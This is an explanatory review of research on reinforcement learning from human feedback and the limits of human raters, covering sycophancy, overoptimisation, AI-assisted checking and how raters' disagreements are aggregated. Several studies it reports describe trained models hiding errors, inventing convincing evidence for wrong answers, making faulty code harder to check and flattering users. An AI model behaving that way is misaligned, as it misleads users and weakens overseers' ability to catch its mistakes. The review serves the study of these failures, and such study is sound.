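Hiding errors looks best to the rater because she sees a success half the time and otherwise an empty log that seems nearly harmless. A model trained on her choices will learn to hide errors. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they read the same log with the same expectations. The incentive disappears only if the rater suspects a hidden error more than half the time she sees an empty log, because the log then looks worse to her than a visible failure.

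Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another example, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly, and a rater who sees no output assumes the assistant didn't try to install it. The assistant learns to print a long report that she would rather not read, because the report proves it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

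They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, choosing the behaviour that looks best to her can go wrong in only two ways, deceptive inflation and overjustification. Compare a truly best behaviour with one that looks better to the rater but is worth less. The second must have a larger gap between its apparent and true value. For any behaviour, that gap equals the average amount by which the rater overestimates it minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. The gap can be larger for the second behaviour only if she overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification because true value is also lost.

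This result identifies the strategy that training rewards most, which a real model might not learn. It also uses "deceptive" in a special sense that doesn't require the AI to intend anything. But some of its assumptions favour RLHF, because it supposes that raters sensibly weigh up what they believe and that developers have unlimited data.

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could sometimes correct for it. If they knew that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they could interpret her approval as approval of holding the ball, not of hovering in front of it. Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction on four versions of their software examples. It produced the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The correction can't work when a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors, because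 developers then can't learn from the user's choices between logs how much she minds the hiding. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to estimate what raters believe, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Training that makes mistakes harder to spot

Raters who have all the material they need may still lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage but only three minutes to judge each answer, while reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would have taken about 15. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether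 a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

Each task had an answer key, so the researchers could compare evaluators' judgements with the truth before and after RLHF. They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to build a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

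| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

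In all three cases approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

The models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading passages and stopped contradicting themselves. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, although those tests were not used in training. When the researchers trained models on the answer key instead, correctness improved and evaluators approved wrong answers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

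The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary preference data can teach a model to mislead people who are short of time, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The models were small even for 2024, the time limits were tight, and the programming result depends on a crude stand-in for raters that most developers wouldn't use. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts, or people with more time to check, would have been harder to mislead.

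### Can AI help people check?

Since then, researchers have tried to make up for raters' limits by combining raters with AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had skilled raters establish which were accurate. They then compared ordinary raters with an AI fact-checker, both with access to web search. The AI judged each sentence 50 times and gave its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict.

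The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was at most 62% confident, the raters' majority was more accurate, at 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Using the raters' majority answer for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only about one sentence in seven. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences.

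They next tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the hard sentences, against a group with no help. Showing web searches and quotations from sources raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a significant difference. The reason became clear when the researchers separated the sentences that the AI had judged correctly from those it had got wrong:

- With search results and quotations, raters did better where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).
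- When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, raters were right about 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Adding its confidence did not prevent this.
- The AI's verdict together with its confidence also misled people, even without the reasoning. The verdict alone did not have a significant effect of this kind.
- Search results without quotations, or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, made little difference either way.

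People relied too much on the AI when it gave them a conclusion and a reason to believe it. Raters given only quotations still had to reach their own verdict. When several of these raters voted on each hard sentence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unaided individual raters from the same pool from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers who use such help would need to keep testing whether it still works.

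Results on a wider range of tasks have been less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about topics including science, long documents and deception. Using confidence to choose between human and AI answers gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was not a reliable way to identify them. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

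In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The people and the model made different mistakes, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried came close, and on average these methods did slightly worse than simply using whichever of the two was more accurate.

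People who had help from AI were also worse at catching its errors. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When raters first saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, even though the answers were in random order and didn't show how confident the model was. There was a similar fall when questions were broken into parts with help from Gemini. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on questions the AI got right. The researchers warn that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference, but the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking.

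In one set of tasks, people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while groups with AI help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. The main purpose of a human check is to stop dangerous plans, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might miss this decline, because the groups with help were better at approving safe plans.

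Researchers could count these mistakes because every question had an answer key. Testing raters for consistency wouldn't have revealed them, since a persuasive error can fool the same person every time. For a question such as how bluntly a chatbot should deliver bad news, any answer key would itself consist of people's judgements. If developers separate out the factual parts, as Coyne recommends, they can check those and show raters the results before asking which answer they prefer.

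## What do raters reward, and how does training amplify it?

Developers can't check every rating, but they can look for patterns across thousands of them, such as a preference for long answers. A reward model learns these patterns whether or not developers want it to, and training can then make the favoured behaviour more common.

### What preference data contain

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such patterns without guessing in advance what they might be. For each pair of answers, software turns each answer into a list of numbers that roughly captures its content and style, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data with a few features at a time, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to any one pair.

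A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't fit. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Finding and describing the features shows only what a dataset can measure, because neither step uses the raters' choices. Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss subjects such as abortion. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content, because they came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. If both answers to every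 request take a secular view, no number of ratings can show whether people would have preferred a religious one.

The last step shows which preferences the raters express. The table gives some of the results, including two from HH-RLHF (the data from Anthropic's 2022 project) and one from Reddit votes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
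| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, vote on answers to their own requests. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons with the clearest refusals and found that one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Raters in HH-RLHF tended to choose the refusal. The datasets also conflict on taste. Flippant jokes help an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix datasets. If 60% of raters in one dataset prefer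 the joke and 60% in another of the same size prefer the serious answer, the combined data give both answers the same score, which matches neither group's preference.

These features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. The examples behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability suggest that Community Alignment's raters rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the request. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since three quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even for a user who wants to waste less energy. Similarly, HH-RLHF's raters may have wanted useful answers, but a model could learn from their choices to sound certain when it isn't.

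The features also leave a good deal unexplained. When used to predict raters' choices, they achieve about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. In Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices in writing, at least one of the features active in a pair matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, in which a language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, and only those that help it reproduce the choices are kept. Movva and colleagues found that this method missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

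### Reversing the raters' choices

Once developers have found a harmful pattern, they can change the data. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena comparisons in which one answer most clearly refused and the other was unsafe, and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of questions with known best answers. Accuracy on the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, hardly changed.

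This is a large gain from a small change, but the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the test doesn't show how a chatbot trained with it would behave. The same swaps changed LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A developer who used the original ranking to judge progress would therefore have been rewarded for unsafe answers.

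Relabelling also replaces the raters' judgement with the developers'. In Coyne's terms, it treats raters as an extension of the developers, who may correct raters they disagree with. That seems right when a user wanted help with a crime, but a developer could use the same method to reverse any preference it disliked.

### Agreement as a feature

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is harder to find in this way because the same sentence can be sycophantic to one user and not to another. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented it in five chatbots and traced part of it to preference data. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted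 a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model that used only these labels predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal, but a model can't both tell the truth and match the user's beliefs when those beliefs are wrong.

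The researchers then tested such conflicts directly with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was hard because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer still scored higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

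Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes, though some sycophancy was present before this training began. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Any explanation of how training amplifies sycophancy also has to account for this decrease.

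### When training makes a behaviour more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains this amplification, starting from the exact solution of the penalised objective. In that solution, an answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(s × r) / Z, where r is the answer's score, s is the strength of training, and Z is the average of exp(s × r) over the starting model's answers.

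Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer, so that the average of g is the share of answers that agree. All the averages below are over the starting model's answers. After training, the share is

average of [g × exp(s × r)] / Z

Before training it was simply the average of g, which is the same as

(average of g) × (average of exp(s × r)) / Z

because the average of exp(s × r) is Z. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives

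change in share = covariance of g and exp(s × r) / Z

Because Z is always positive, training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when that agreement correlates positively with the exponentiated score across the starting model's answers. The same holds for any other behaviour that g might record, such as refusing or using bullet points.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose the starting model agrees with the belief in 40% of its answers and the training strength, s, is 2. Each answer is weighted by exp(s × r), where r is its score. If corrections score 0, their weight is 1 and the weight of agreeing answers is exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. The average weight, Z, is then 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.69. The covariance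 between agreement and weight is 0.4 × 2.72 − 0.4 × 1.69 = 0.41, and dividing it by Z gives an increase in agreement of 0.24. The trained model therefore agrees with the false belief in about 64% of its answers. At strength 4 the figure would be about 83%, even though raters still choose the correction 38% of the time.

A model that rarely agrees with the false belief before training is much safer, because training has little to amplify. If it agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same raters and the same training at strength 2 would raise this to less than 3%.

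Because the formula uses the exponential of the score, a few very high-scoring answers can affect the result more than the average score does. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Corrections have the higher average score, and training at strength 0.5 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 40% to about 38%. But training at strength 2 raises it to about 61%. A developer who saw sycophancy fall during light training couldn't assume it would keep falling with stronger training.

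### How common is the tilt?

The scores come from raters' choices, and in this analysis only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can tilt them towards agreement. Under light training, the tilt depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so counting which side wins more comparisons is not enough to predict it. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer an excellent correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.28. Corrections therefore have the higher average score, even though agreement is the more popular choice in most comparisons.

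Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a hesitant suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that supported the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers supporting the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The corrections therefore scored higher on most questions, which fits the mixed results for Claude 2.

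The researchers next had a reward model pick the best of several answers that a chatbot gave without being told to agree or disagree. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had tended to score higher, and less sycophantic where correction had. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

This is good evidence that the direction of the tilt predicts the direction of the change. The exact formula assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so real training may change the behaviour by a different amount.

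### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

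The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

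The covariance result shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a correction scores 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer on the main signal but 0.5 lower in user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction is ahead by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, and training reduces sycophancy. If they make up half, the agreeing answer is ahead by 0.10, and training increases sycophancy. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or measured how much each change contributed.

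OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. If users' approval had helped make the model sycophantic, a trial that also relied on their approval was unlikely to reveal it.

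### What flattery does to the people who rate it

The earlier study of Claude conversations couldn't show whether risky advice caused users' higher ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that could test causation, because the researchers chose which kind of reply each person saw.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across three sets of requests, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder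 describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

In two experiments, with about 800 people each, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants whose actions were endorsed rated the quality of the reply 9 to 15% higher than those whose actions were criticised. They also trusted its source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return.

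In the live conversations, participants with the flattering chatbot also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined cases. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Whether the tone was warmer or more neutral made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI system.

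The experiments compare approving replies with disapproving ones and include no neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. The participants were all in the United States, and the main results concern what people intended to do, not what they did. Even so, the experiments show that the feature that makes a reply bad advice can also raise its rating. A reward model that perfectly predicted these participants' ratings would give higher scores to replies that side with them.

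### When the score stops tracking raters

Flattery earns high scores because raters choose it. An answer can also earn a high score that raters would not support, because the reward model that assigns the scores only approximates their choices. If training optimises too strongly for the score, these errors let the score keep rising while the answers get worse by the raters' own standard. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

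In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when answers are optimised against a learned reward model. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, stood in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

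One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting model, as a KL divergence, is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that distance, the gold score follows the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gold score about a third below the peak. The researchers chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it.

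Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean will, on average, be 2 points above the mean in true quality. The other 2 points are error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger or more systematic on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

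Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made training settle earlier but did not raise the peak, and the gold score at any given distance from that model was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their analysis, the gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL distance from the starting model and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further from the starting model than the data can support adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of their tests,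 which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the greatest possible gain by a factor of about 1.4. In both studies, the gold model was also right by definition. More comparisons from human raters bring a proxy closer to those raters' choices, but if the raters favour a false answer 62% of the time, extra ratings will only measure that rate more precisely.

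### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example with a score gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and the trained model agrees in 40% of its answers, as it did before training. The rest of its behaviour stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

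A model that supports a false belief 40% of the time is still a poor source of advice, so a developer would probably want a larger penalty. A penalty of 1 would reduce the share to about 20%. Detecting when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees is harder than choosing a penalty, since people often imply their beliefs and a chatbot can support them by leaving things out. In some cases, such as a quarrel between friends, there may be no false statement to detect. Training may also produce answers that flatter the user without triggering the detector. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested whether their minimal version preserves more of a model's other abilities.

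Changing the reward model's input takes less work. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, Claude 2's reward model picked less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested, although it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

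Developers could also have one group of people write the requests and another judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make models less sycophantic, because someone who believes a myth is likely to rate a correction as wrong. Suppose that people who believe the myth choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If users who believe the myth judge the answers to their own requests, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge them and only one in five believes the myth, it wins 48% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%). InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and LMArena's votes come from the users who wrote the requests.

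That study did not test the conjecture, and some evidence suggests that separating raters from users would only partly solve the problem. The raters who judged the 266 misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study were not the users who held them, yet they still sometimes chose the flattering answer. Participants in two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues only imagined being in the conflict, but they too rated flattery more highly. Raters who are told to judge an answer as the user would may therefore take on the user's bias. Separation also has a drawback, because the person who wrote a request usually knows best what it was for.

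Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. He argues that errors such as a false statement or a contradiction are separate and checkable, while a judgement of which answer is better mixes accuracy with tone and much else. This could help a rater who knows the facts notice an error behind a pleasant tone. It wouldn't help a rater who shares the user's mistake, and an LMArena user whose request a chatbot refused would presumably call the refusal wrong. The paper includes no experiments, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still require positive preferences.

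OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could catch advice that people come to regret, but not advice whose faults they never notice, and the participants who read flattery were more inclined to return. A few days later, OpenAI also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. In such a case, the judgement of a few expert testers would override the ratings of many more users.

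## Whose preferences count when raters disagree?

OpenAI said openly whose judgement would count when it promised that a few expert testers could overrule many satisfied users. Developers also decide this, less openly, whenever they fit one reward model to raters who disagree. Some raters disagree only because their answers are unstable, but people with firm, well-informed views also differ.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

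Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same request. Of these raters, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. Each rater always chooses according to their own ranking, and each pair of answers comes up equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
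| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranks B first. The fitted scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. They imply that B beats A 63% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooling everyone's comparisons always ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. A model fits the pooled comparisons best when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. The model always predicts a higher average for an answer with a higher score, so the answer with the higher real average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

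Putting B first may be reasonable, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. According to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's verdict. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it produces a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats. A beats both of the others, so it now comes first.

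The winner can also depend on which answers the developers include. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. Halpern and colleagues are particularly concerned about near-duplicates, because language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. If the comparisons included nine versions of A that raters couldn't tell apart, each version's win rates would add up to 5.10 and B's to 5.05, so a version of A would come first. Developers can give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but they then have to decide what counts as similar.

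Raters may even gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55% pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so their favourite, A, would win. A paid contractor has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Equal votes, unequal stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1. For the other 20%, it is worth +50, because without the information they may not realise they can afford college. Including it is therefore worth an average of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points per user. Yet 80% of raters choose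 the answer that leaves it out, so training would make the chatbot mention the grant less.

If the poorer students gained only 1 point, the average would be −0.6, and leaving the information out would be better on average. The raters' choices would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from pooled comparisons like these, however many comparisons developers collect. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

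Collecting more information from each person would help show how strong their preferences are. If everyone makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions. Other researchers use the time a person takes to choose as a sign of how much they care.

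### How much benefit can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify how much benefit users could lose. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that these utilities can meaningfully be averaged across users. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the benefit they could have had.

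In this analysis, each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model. The score gap between two answers is c times the difference in their utility to that user, where c measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. People make more errors when they care less, so win rates contain some information about how much they care. As c grows, this information disappears and the possible distortion rises.

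Even with errors, some loss is unavoidable. Take c = 4.60, so that a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of users value answer A at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority rejects it only about 61% of the time, so every answer wins about half of its comparisons with every other. Nobody could tell from these results that A is better on average, although its average utility is 0.19 and the other answers' is 0.08.

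If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c / 2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

when there are many possible answers. The table compares RLHF with the method that Gölz and colleagues favour, Nash learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | If c = 4.60 |
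|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, with or without a limit on moving away from the starting model | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF without such a limit | More than D, at most D² | At most about 5.5 |
| RLHF with such a limit | Can grow exponentially with c, and has no upper bound for some ways of choosing pairs | No general guarantee |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, so it doesn't need a single score for each answer. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, the method gives each answer some of the time. In the example with 55% and 45%, it would always give A, the answer that 45% of raters rank last. Its guarantee concerns average utility in the worst case, so it can do worse than RLHF in a particular case.

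RLHF does badly when raters mostly compare answers that the model can hardly ever give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve answer C, but the starting model almost never produces C, and C stays rare because training limits how far the model can move from its starting point. One set of scores can't fit all the win rates, so the scores fit the comparisons with C accurately but may put A and B in the wrong order, even though A and B are the only answers the trained model can realistically choose between.

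Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as c × B, where B limits how far the compared answers differ in frequency from the starting model's own answers. With no mismatch, the unavoidable loss remains, but the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a good reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers and to be wary of reusing another model's data.

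Both analyses add up utilities across people, which requires a common scale that comparisons don't provide. Average utility can also be high while a minority is badly served. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, also judge voting rules by whether they meet basic conditions called axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of these axioms to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking of the answers agrees with the majority of raters on every pair, the scores follow that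 ranking.

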